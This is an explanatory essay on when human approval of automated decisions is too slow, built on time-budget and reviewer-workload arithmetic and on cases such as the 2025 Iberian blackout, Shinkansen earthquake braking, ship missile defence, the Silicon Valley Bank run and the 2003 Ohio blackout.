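# Delegating decisions to AI when human approval is too slow

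## When is human approval too slow?

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard on automatic systems. A machine proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Approval fails when an action is needed sooner than any person can answer, or when more requests arrive than the available people can read. Both problems are older than artificial intelligence. A power failure, for example, can require action before anyone has time to approve it.

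On 28 April 2025, at 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts in the Spanish province of Granada disconnected from the grid. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. The losses pushed the voltage up, and the higher voltage tripped more generators. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the full blackout at 12:33:29.

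Spain's grid had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand, which took longer than the time left before the grid collapsed. Power Magazine reported that operators had disconnected some of the idle reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low.

A faster human response might not have saved the grid. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, argues that reactors are static devices and cannot replace the continuous voltage control that generators failed to provide. The operator has an interest in that account, but the expert panel also found that some generators did not follow the rules, and ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Automatic schemes that disconnect customers to rescue a failing grid operated in Spain and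 Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by too much voltage. After 12:32:57, any remedy had to work without waiting for a person and also had to address the excess voltage.

Whether human approval is too slow depends on the time budget and the approval delay. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of an event and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. The approval delay is the time a person needs to notice a request, understand it, decide and pass the decision on. In the Iberian blackout, the time budget was at most 24 seconds, counted from the first disconnection. But the panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours earlier, and people had time to make decisions in those two hours. They damped oscillations using a procedure agreed by the French and Spanish operators, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within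 the permitted range. They also connected reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. If anyone had known how to recognize the morning's variations as a warning, the time budget would have been hours.

### In, on and out of the loop

Any controlled process repeats a cycle in which instruments sense the state of things, someone or something decides what to do, and a device or a person acts, which changes the state. Military writers divide sensing into observing and orienting, so their cycle has four steps, which are observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article on cyber defence in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed while a person makes the decisions.

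The usual terms describe the person's role in this cycle. With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article on military robots, makes the same three distinctions and adds that autonomy in this sense depends on a machine's relationship to its human controller, not on its intelligence. A landmine is out of the loop, so it is more autonomous than a chess program that suggests moves to a player.

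War on the Rocks reserves the third category, out of the loop, for machines that people are unable to stop. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for people who work on product regulation, defines it by timing: the machine senses, decides and acts, and the user cannot intervene in time. The second definition is better for this subject because it covers a supervisor who has a working stop button but only four seconds to use it. That supervisor is formally on the loop but out of it in practice. Whether a person is on the loop therefore depends partly on the event, and operators in the same control room can be on the loop for a slow fault and out of it for a fast one.

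The labels are also ambiguous. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics and AI, warns that "in the loop" means little until one specifies which loop, since the word can cover anything from a strategic decision to a single real-time operation. On the Spanish grid, operators were in the loop for the shunt reactors, because a person had to switch them. They were out of the loop when protective devices disconnected generators, which took a fraction of the time. Yet people had influenced those disconnections too, by choosing the devices' settings in advance, and the panel found that many settings diverged from the requirements or from what the system needed.

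DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the US Department of Defense, concludes that the idea of a human in the loop worked for simple, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown complex. He also suspects that it survives partly because it is reassuring. Some of that reassurance is mistaken. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often say US policy requires a human in the loop for such weapons, but the directive in question contains no such requirement. These are fair complaints about careless use, but the terms are still useful if one says which action is meant and how much time the person has.

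A finer scale for dividing work between a human operator and a computer predates most of this debate. Sheridan and Verplank set it out in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely under water. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and most later writers use their version, which is paraphrased here.

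| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
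| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

Level 5 is per-request approval, meaning the machine may take an action only after a person has agreed to that particular action. An operator who is asleep, busy or undecided therefore prevents it. Level 6 looks only slightly different, but there the machine acts if the operator doesn't respond. Which level is safer depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm, which can't be determined from the scale.

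In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects to ranking automation on a single scale because it implies that every gain in automation means an equal loss of human control. He proposes two separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a great deal of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already made the single scale more flexible by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then rank high on the scale for one stage and low for another. Having a machine gather and arrange the evidence helps a slow approver considerably, but the person still needs time to choose.

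### Delay and volume

Per-request approval has to meet two separate conditions, and a system can pass either one while failing the other.

Take delay first. Let *B* be the time budget, *S* the time the machine needs to detect the event and raise a request, *H* the approval delay and *A* the time the action needs to take effect. Approval can work only if

*S* + *H* + *A* < *B*.

Suppose a fault becomes irreversible 60 seconds after its first sign, the instruments take 5 seconds to report it, and the remedy takes 10 seconds to work. That leaves the operator 45 seconds to approve the remedy, so one who needs two minutes is too slow. The average response time is the wrong figure to use, because an operator who usually answers in 30 seconds but takes a minute one time in five will be too late for a fifth of the faults.

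At level 6 the machine no longer has to wait for a yes, but the veto window is useful only where the person could have approved in time anyway. The window has to be at least as long as the approval delay, or the person cannot use it, and it has to end early enough for the action to take effect within the time budget. A window *W* must therefore satisfy *H* ≤ *W* ≤ *B* − *S* − *A*. In the example, the operator needs two minutes, so a 45-second window closes before the answer comes, and a two-minute window lets the fault run its course. A veto rule does let the machine act when the operator never answers.

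The second condition is that the time needed to review an hour's requests does not exceed the time reviewers have available in that hour. At two minutes each, 120 requests an hour take 240 minutes to review, which would fully occupy four reviewers with no breaks or other work. Keeping four reviewers on duty day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 employees working 40 hours each.

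Four reviewers are too few because requests do not arrive evenly spaced. Reviewers cannot make up in busy spells for time they spend idle in quiet ones, so at full load the queue grows without limit over time. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution with a two-minute mean, a fifth reviewer brings the average wait down to a little over a minute, and a sixth brings it to about 17 seconds. This wait counts toward the approval delay, so with five reviewers the average answer takes more than three minutes although the review takes only two. A system with too few reviewers can therefore fail the delay condition even when one person with one request would have passed it.

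Apart from this link, the two conditions are independent. The Iberian operators faced one event, and extra colleagues would not have given them more than 24 seconds. Volume can make approval too slow even when no request is urgent. Three reviewers can clear 90 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour, so 240 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, and each following day adds 240 more. Even if every decision could wait a week, the delay would eventually exceed a week.

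Human approval quickly becomes too slow for businesses that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* gives the example of 50 agents that each make 20 calls to other software in an hour, with one call in ten going to a person for approval. That makes 100 requests an hour, which the article estimates would occupy more than three full-time reviewers. The article takes these figures from an analysis it does not name, so they are not evidence of how often agents really need approval, but the estimate is correct if each request takes about two minutes. At that rate, reviewing every call instead of one in ten would take more than 33 reviewers.

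Sampling can reduce the load much further. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that has a very small probability of consulting a person before each action, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. If it consulted a person on one action in a thousand, the thousand calls in the last example would become one question an hour. But nearly every action would then depend on a prediction of human judgement, and a person would see too few cases to catch a rare error before it happens.

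Reviewers can also meet the volume condition on paper by reading faster. At ten seconds a request, one reviewer gets through all 120 in 20 minutes. The formula has to use the time it takes to understand a request, because a reviewer who approves one in less time has not understood it, even if the log records an approval.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw delay in human control as a general danger. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a December 1959 lecture printed in *Science* the next May, rejects the common belief that people can always correct a machine they have built. Wiener didn't assume that machines would be cleverer than people, only that they act much faster on a limited range of tasks. People may well be able to understand any machine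 eventually, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before it finishes its task. Criticism after that point may be correct but useless. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

The second step of Wiener's argument is that people may have a way to change a machine's course but lack the information that would tell them to use it. In his words, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." This follows from his view of human action as feedback, in which people correct what they do by perceiving its results. He compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves are sound but the patient cannot stand because they have no sense of where their limbs are. Operators who have an off switch but no timely view of what the machine is doing are like the patient with ataxia.

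According to pv magazine, the inquiry into the Iberian blackout found that, besides the slow manual switching, operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. Even with instant switching, they would have had to decide when to switch without that information.

Wiener's other example runs more slowly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt an owner who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. A person could follow everything the factory does, but the owner's information arrives more slowly than the losses build up. Wiener said the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. "Too slow" therefore has to be judged against a time budget, since a reply within a day is soon enough for some decisions and too late for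 others.

Wiener measured nothing, and his best evidence that machines can outpace their makers was a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, which shows skill more than speed. His claim about speed doesn't need that example, because it follows from the delay condition alone. If a machine's effects are complete before a person has seen and understood them, no amount of human intelligence helps in that instance. But the claim does require the effects to be permanent. Wiener warned about action that is both "fast and irrevocable", and irrevocability matters as much as speed. If people can easily reverse a fast action, late criticism is still useful, and if they can stop a process while they think, its speed matters much less.

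Wiener advised that when people can neither follow nor reverse what a machine does, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This lets people decide earlier and more calmly, but they must then choose how much to settle in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next a genie, and one with standing authority to pursue broad, long-range aims a sovereign. A genie stops when people are slow to give the next command, but a sovereign keeps working, so any mistake in the authority it was given keeps having effects until someone notices the mistake and can still withdraw that authority.

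## Which decisions leave no time for a person?

Approval delay is easiest to measure when the decision is simple, and many researchers have measured something close to it in drivers taking back control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from a warning, or a dangerous event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 averages, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

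Differences in conditions explain much of that spread. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time, but a driver who has gone months without a warning lacks that practice. Almost all the studies used simulators, so they provide little evidence of how people behave in real danger. They also measured only the time until the driver first moved the controls, whether or not the driver had understood the situation. For these reasons, the approval delay in a real car may well be longer than 2.72 seconds.

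Drivers' take-over times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (the correlation was 0.82). Suppose a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour is seven seconds, or 233 metres, from a stationary obstacle. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 69 metres, so the driver must start braking within 4.9 seconds. Groups holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds, which is soon enough, but a driver more than 1.3 seconds slower than that would hit the obstacle.

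People also take longer to respond when they have more time. Larger time budgets added 1.35 seconds to the average response, and in the slowest experiment, drivers watching a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. An earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, linked longer budgets to better takeovers and suggested that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. The fastest measured times therefore show how quickly people can act under pressure, and a good decision probably takes longer.

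Better warnings shorten the delay, though estimates of the effect differ widely. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts cut take-over time by 64.7 per cent, and displays projected into the driver's line of sight cut it by 14.8 per cent. Zhang's team found that an alert shortened take-over time by 0.58 seconds compared with no alert, about a fifth of their overall average.

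### Time budgets from seconds to days

Even the fastest group of drivers needed 0.69 seconds. Protective relays on power lines and share-trading programs act in thousandths of a second, so nobody can approve their actions one by one. A flood on a long river or an epidemic may give officials days or weeks, and an intruder in a computer network can take from minutes to months. The cases in between need closer measurement.

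A missile approaching a warship leaves the least time. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that serves as a ship's last defence, has a range of only a couple of miles, and many supersonic missiles cover half a mile to a mile each second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. Such a missile would cross the gun's range in two to four seconds. In experiments on drivers taking over from automated cars, drivers were most often given three, four, six or seven seconds, and responded on average after 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the 2011 earthquake off north-eastern Japan, the brakes on high-speed trains came on about 10 seconds before shaking strong enough to require a stop, according to the Government of Japan (2013).

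Bank runs are much slower. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced a large loss on 8 March 2023, and the state regulator closed it two days later, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

| Event | Time available | Response | What mainly sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile within range of a ship's gun | 2–4 seconds | Gun fires automatically | An opponent |
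| Obstacle ahead of an automated car, in common experiments | 3–7 seconds | Driver acts after 1.1–3.0 seconds on average | Physics |
| Strong shaking on a Japanese railway, 2011 | About 10 seconds | Trains brake automatically | Physics |
| Voltage collapse in Spain, 2025 | At most 24 seconds | Operators switch reactors by hand, too late | Physics |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 2 days | Officials and bankers move collateral, too late | Institutions' own rules |

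### What sets the limit

The time limit on a decision can come from physics, an opponent, commercial competition or an institution's own choices. Only the limits set by physics are fixed. Nobody can slow an earthquake's waves or shorten the distance a car needs to brake on a given road.

Even so, designers can gain some time within a physical limit, because the time budget starts at the first detectable sign and people choose where to put the detectors. Japanese railways now use seismographs on the sea floor, closer to where many large earthquakes begin. According to JR East's *在来線地震時運転規制における社外地震計情報の活用* (2025), a notice about the company's ordinary lines, these should cut the time from detection to emergency stop by up to about 20 seconds compared with the company's own instruments. JR West's *山陽新幹線早期地震検知警報システムに活用する海底地震計情報の追加について* (2026) also gives a gain of up to about 20 seconds, for earthquakes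 off the island of Shikoku and the coast to its west.

Attackers are harder to plan for than earthquakes because they can learn how long a defence takes and try to act faster. Until the attacker adapts, defenders can still gain time by detecting attacks from further away or by placing several defences one behind another, which is the remedy Defense Industry Daily describes for fast missiles.

In competition between firms, by contrast, being slow does harm only because rivals are faster. A share trader who is alone in pausing for a person to approve each order loses trades to rivals who don't. If the exchange delays everyone equally, nobody loses their place, and each trader loses much less by taking time for human judgement.

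An institution sets its own opening hours, deadlines, staffing and the speed at which customers can move money. It can change many of these without anyone else's consent. People easily mistake them for physical limits, especially in a crisis, when a deadline that someone chose years ago is just as binding.

### Stopping trains before the shaking

Earthquake warning on the Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed railway, shows why removing human approval can be uncontroversial. An earthquake sends out a weak, fast P-wave and a slower S-wave, which does most of the shaking. JR East's *地震発生時に新幹線をさらに早く緊急停止させます* (2023) describes how a seismograph detects the P-wave and estimates the distance and direction of the epicentre and the earthquake's magnitude. The magnitude determines how much of the line has to stop, and substations stop the trains there by cutting the power. As a backup, a separate rule triggers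 a stop based on the strength of the S-wave.

Estimating the magnitude takes most of the time. The estimate depends on the size of the P-wave, which usually grows from one second to the next, so the same reading implies a different magnitude after one second than after four. The railway's old formula used the same coefficients throughout. The new one uses different coefficients for each second, which brings the estimate close to the true magnitude sooner. When the company ran the new formula on 13 earthquakes from the previous three years, the average time from detecting the P-wave to cutting the power fell from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. A train at 320 kilometres an hour covers about 230 metres in the 2.6 seconds saved.

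All 13 were earthquakes that had already stopped trains, so the comparison can't show how often the faster formula will react to harmless ones. Nordot, a Japanese news site, reported that earthquakes already caused about 20 stops a year and that the more sensitive system would probably add four. The company's president accepted the extra stops in order to put safety first.

An unnecessary stop does little harm, so the rule can be crude. Let *c* be the harm from an unnecessary stop and *L* the harm from failing to stop when the track is about to shake violently. Stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of violent shaking exceeds roughly *c*/*L*. If a needless stop does a thousandth as much harm as a missed one, even a 0.2 per cent chance of violent shaking justifies braking. The machine doesn't need to be nearly certain, so a person's second opinion is of little use. It brakes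 when the estimated magnitude is 5.5 or more. An official asked to approve the stop would have only the same estimate to go on, and in 2011 would have had to answer within the 10 seconds that the early warning gained.

Those seconds gave trains time to brake in 2011. According to the Government of Japan, trains running at about 270 kilometres an hour had slowed to about 100 before the strongest shaking. But braking early does not guarantee safety. In an earthquake in March 2022, 16 of the 17 cars of a Shinkansen train derailed even though automatic braking was in place. The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt* cites an investigator's view that the train derailed just before or just after it had stopped. If so, a faster decision by a person or a machine would have made no difference.

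### Missiles a few seconds away

Close-in defence against missiles works at similar speed, but a mistake can be far more serious. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a target, then checks whether the target has been destroyed. Its designers intended it to respond faster than people can, according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from one of the navy's research centres. RTX, which makes the gun, says in *Last line of defense* that a Phalanx stopped a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, seconds before it would have hit the USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors on board.

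A ship's longer-range missiles allow more time to decide, but a faster incoming missile can remove much of it. The Sea Sparrow, an older interceptor, works best against targets 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres away, which it reaches in 6 to 25 seconds, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Suppose the ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 0.3 kilometres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile covers 1.8 kilometres during the interceptor's six-second flight, so to hit it at 1.5 kilometres, the ship must fire when the missile is 3.3 kilometres away, about 56 seconds after detection. If the missile flies at 0.8 kilometres a second, the ship must fire when the missile is 6.3 kilometres away, only 17 seconds after detection.

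The crew has to detect the missile, identify it and decide to fire within those 17 seconds, and if they use all of that time they lose any chance of a second shot with that interceptor. A more distant sensor could give them longer, as every extra 10 kilometres of warning adds 12.5 seconds against the faster missile. The National Academies describes an automatic fire-control system in which the human operator's only role is to intervene in the automatic process. That puts the operator on the loop, but with very little time to intervene.

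The crew makes its main decision before a missile appears, when it chooses the Phalanx's mode. The gun has a manual mode, in which it recommends firing and an operator fires it, and an automatic mode, in which it does everything itself. The crew can take as long to choose as the ship's approach to dangerous waters allows, and can consider things that there is no time to check during an attack, such as whether friendly aircraft are likely to come near. When the target is slower than a missile, an operator may have time to decide whether to fire. RTX says that newer versions can be used against helicopters and fast boats, and that they have control stations from which operators can identify targets by sight before firing.

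A railway's rule is easy because an unnecessary stop only delays passengers, but an unnecessary interception may kill an aircraft's crew, so a ship cannot fire on a 0.2 per cent suspicion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a public discussion quoted in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that he had never heard anyone object to AI intercepting incoming missiles, or propose that it decide on nuclear launches. As a hard case between the two, he described an aircraft apparently on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time to ask a person, and asked how certain the system would have to be.

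### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's rescuers had far more time than the crew of any warship, but still not enough. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on Thursday, almost a quarter of all deposits, and $100 billion more on Friday, when the regulator closed the bank. *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* (Sablik, 2024) compares this with Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, which lost 10 per cent of its deposits over 16 days in 2008. The rules for large banks assumed a slower run, and required them to hold enough liquid assets to cover the loss of 25 to 40 per cent of big uninsured deposits over a month.

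A bank in this position borrows against its securities, and the lenders needed time to arrange it. Silicon Valley Bank first asked its regional Federal Home Loan Bank, one of a group of institutions that lend to other banks with money they raise by issuing debt, generally while markets are open. The request came at midday in California, too late to process that day, according to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*. The bank turned down a smaller loan and asked for $20 billion of its collateral to be moved to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, but the transfer needed further procedural steps. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that staff worked with the bank through the afternoon and evening and the next morning to pledge as much collateral as they could, as Insurance Journal's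 *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023) reports. For some securities, the deadline for same-day borrowing was 9:15 a.m. Pacific time. The bank had not tested its access to the discount window in 2022.

Sources disagree on whether more time would have saved the bank. According to *Lender of Last Resort* (2025), a paper on emergency lending, the bank was still solvent and had substantial collateral, but operational limits and regulators' decisions kept it from borrowing enough. The Federal Reserve (2023) told Congress that the bank had neither the cash nor the collateral to meet the withdrawals. The $20 billion transfer would have covered only a fifth of Friday's requests, so finishing it a few hours sooner would probably not have saved the bank unless news of the loan had calmed depositors. Pledging much more collateral weeks earlier might have saved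 it.

The warning signs appeared even earlier. Interest rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent between March and December 2022, which cut the value of the bank's long-term securities, and the bank removed its protection against rising rates as they began to climb. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that examiners should have looked harder at this risk. Recognizing it would have given people far longer to act, as would recognizing the voltage swings on the Spanish grid on the morning of the blackout.

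Valuing collateral and deciding whether a bank is sound enough to lend to require judgement, and a machine that lent to any bank losing deposits would sometimes lend to an insolvent one. The proposed reforms mostly leave that judgement to people and give them more time for it. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior economists and financial officials, proposed that banks pledge enough collateral in advance to cover everything depositors could suddenly withdraw. This would also remove one reason to run, because depositors who know the bank can pay everyone gain little by withdrawing first. A US Senate bill would keep the discount window open until 8 p.m. and give weight to collateral pledged in advance and to successful tests of access, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026).

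Longer payment hours can also make it harder to rescue a bank. The Federal Reserve (2025) has decided to run Fedwire, its system for large payments between banks, 22 hours a day, six days a week. Unless the discount window, where banks borrow from the Federal Reserve, keeps similar hours, a bank could lose deposits on an evening when it cannot borrow there. The Federal Reserve is considering adding lending days at the discount window alongside the change.

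### What an extra hour would change

Two questions separate these cases better than speed does. Would a person decide differently with ample time, and could anyone make that time available? For a driver, ample time might be 10 seconds.

For the railway, both answers are close to no. An official with an hour to study the seismograph would cancel some of the 20 or so stops a year, but the saving would be small, and no arrangement of sensors could provide that hour, so automatic braking gives up very little. At the bank, by contrast, lenders with more time might have lent more, or refused on better grounds, and institutions could have provided that time by accepting collateral in advance and keeping later hours. Automating the loan because the run was fast would have removed the lenders' judgement and left the avoidable deadlines in place.

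Sometimes people have time to review a decision, but the review would never change it. A manager who has a day to consider each routine refund and approves every one adds little but delay. But approving every request is weak evidence that the extra time makes no difference, because a manager who never reads the requests would have the same record. A better check is to have someone examine a sample carefully, with plenty of time, and count how many decisions they would change.

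Altman's aircraft is the hardest case, because an extra hour could well change the decision and there isn't an hour once the aircraft is close. People can still decide beforehand how certain the system must be to fire, and where and when it may fire at all. Since they don't know which aircraft will come, they must also decide what the system does when it is less certain than they required.

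## What do grid relays, reactor trips and aircraft collision alarms show?

Engineers gave machines advance authority to act long before anyone considered giving it to AI. Relays disconnect faulty power lines, trip systems shut down nuclear reactors, and cockpit alarms tell pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. People chose beforehand which measurements should trigger each of these actions, and nobody reviews that choice during an emergency. All three systems have been used for decades, and investigators have studied their failures closely. In some failures a device acted when waiting would have been better, and in others people overrode a device that was right.

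### Relays and load shedding

When a high-voltage line touches a tree, a large current flows to the ground and can wreck equipment if it continues. A protective relay can disconnect the line in less than a tenth of a second. The most common kind on transmission lines measures the voltage and current at one end of the line and divides the voltage by the current to get the line's apparent impedance, in ohms. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so the impedance falls, and it falls further the nearer the fault is. If the impedance stays inside one of the relay's preset zones for that zone's set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line.

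The nearest zone covers 80 per cent of the line and has no delay. The next reaches slightly past the far end and has a short delay. The outermost zone, zone 3, reaches far beyond the line as a backup and waits one or two seconds so that devices closer to the fault can act first. Zone 3 is hard to set well because an overloaded line with a low voltage can give the same reading as a distant short circuit. The figures below are invented and leave out the phase angle between voltage and current, which a real relay also uses.

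| Condition of a 345-kilovolt line | Voltage to ground | Current | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 199 kV | 800 A | 249 ohms |
| Heavy overload, low voltage | 180 kV | 2,300 A | 78 ohms |
| Short circuit | 100 kV | 5,000 A | 20 ohms |

A relay that trips below 88 ohms disconnects the line in both the overload and the short circuit. Lowering the threshold to 55 ohms keeps the line connected in the overload but still disconnects it in the short circuit. A Michigan utility made this change to some of its relays after the 2003 blackout.

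Relays of this kind protect single pieces of equipment, while automatic load shedding keeps supply and demand in balance. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. At about 59.3 hertz, relays start to disconnect blocks of customers that the utility has chosen in advance, so that the rest can keep power. The relays disconnect more blocks as the frequency keeps falling. They disconnect the last block just above 57.5 hertz, the point at which generators disconnect to prevent damage.

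### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Transmission lines in northern Ohio began failing at 15:05 that afternoon, several after touching trees that the utility had not trimmed. The utility's alarm system had also failed, and judging by its logs, one of the two operators on duty apparently did not know this until 15:45. For an hour, people could still have prevented what followed, possibly by disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron who were using about 1,500 megawatts.

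At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, an important route for power into the area from the south-east. The line had no short circuit, but it was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage. This put the ratio of voltage to current inside zone 3, and the relay operated as designed. In the next five minutes, relays disconnected 13 more important lines in the same way, and each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

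If the relays had waited, the overloaded lines might have carried on for 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something and caused a real short circuit. One line had lasted 20 minutes that afternoon at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load. Investigators thought that a slower decline, lasting between 15 minutes and an hour, could have let people recognise the problem and disconnect customers. The relays cut the time budget from many minutes to almost nothing. But the operators had not used the hour they already had, so extra minutes might not have saved the grid. The investigators concluded that the relays greatly widened the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it.

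Load shedding had mixed results that day. New York disconnected 10,648 megawatts of demand in steps, but the eastern part of the state, including New York City, still lost power. Most of New England stayed on, as did a pocket of western New York with about 5,700 megawatts of demand. Both areas had enough generation left to meet the remaining demand. Elsewhere many generators had already shut down, at thresholds nobody had coordinated with the load-shedding scheme. The Perry nuclear plant in Ohio, for example, disconnected as designed when the frequency fell too low, which took 1,223 megawatts from an area already short of power.

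### Why correct protection can spread a failure

The blackout could spread without any of these devices malfunctioning. For example, if ten identical lines share 800 megawatts, each carries 80, and each might have a relay that trips above 95. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and no relay trips. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to carry 100 each, so all eight relays trip. Each relay responds correctly to the load on its own line, but it has no information about the other lines, and tripping changes the load they carry.

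Grid planners therefore make sure the system can survive the loss of any single element, but this doesn't protect it when several losses come close together. It is hard to solve this by raising every relay's limit, because a generator or transformer that stays connected too long may need months of repair, whereas a line that a relay has disconnected may be back in service within minutes. An undamaged generator can also help restart the grid.

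The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread in a similar way, but through rising voltage instead of rising load. Many Spanish generators were keeping the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When protection systems disconnected these generators, they stopped absorbing it and the voltage rose. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) puts the loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds.

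Preset rules had already contributed to the blackout before the first large disconnection. About 500 megawatts of large renewable plants reduced their output from 12:32. These plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less of it as the voltage was rising. Protection in the inverters of some rooftop solar units also disconnected them, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts in the same minute. POWER attributes part of this rise to rooftop units. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), based on the panel's earlier factual report, leaves open whether the cause was small generators, higher consumption or both.

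A local reading can differ widely from the state of the grid, as it did when the transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57. Its overvoltage protection acted on the 220-kilovolt side, where several wind and solar plants fed in. According to Modern Power Systems, the national 400-kilovolt grid on the other side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. The reading may have been a sound reason to protect the transformer, but the disconnection also removed reactive power absorption that the grid needed.

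Load shedding was the wrong remedy for this event. It starts when the frequency falls, which began only at 12:33:19, when the voltage was already out of control. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, and ENTSO-E found that lightly loaded lines had helped to push the voltage up, so load shedding may have made the problem worse. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 megawatts and Portugal lost its entire load of 5,900 megawatts.

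Other relays, on the lines between France and Spain, detected that the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe and disconnected it. This kept the failure from spreading further. France lost only about 7 megawatts of load, although one of its nuclear plants shut down. The imbalance in Spain and Portugal kept growing after the separation.

The ENTSO-E panel's main recommendations concern voltage control, generators' protection settings and defence plans that can cope with fast changes in voltage. They would change the instructions that people give to machines in advance, but would not require an operator to approve a relay's signal before the breaker opens.

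### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor trip system has an easier decision to make than a grid relay, because stopping the chain reaction is almost always the safe choice for the plant. In a typical design, four separate channels have their own sensors for quantities such as neutron flux (a measure of the reactor's power), coolant pressure, temperature and flow. Each channel votes to trip if any of its readings crosses a fixed limit. When two channels vote to trip, the system opens breakers that cut the current to the electromagnets holding up the control rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. They also drop if the current fails for any other reason.

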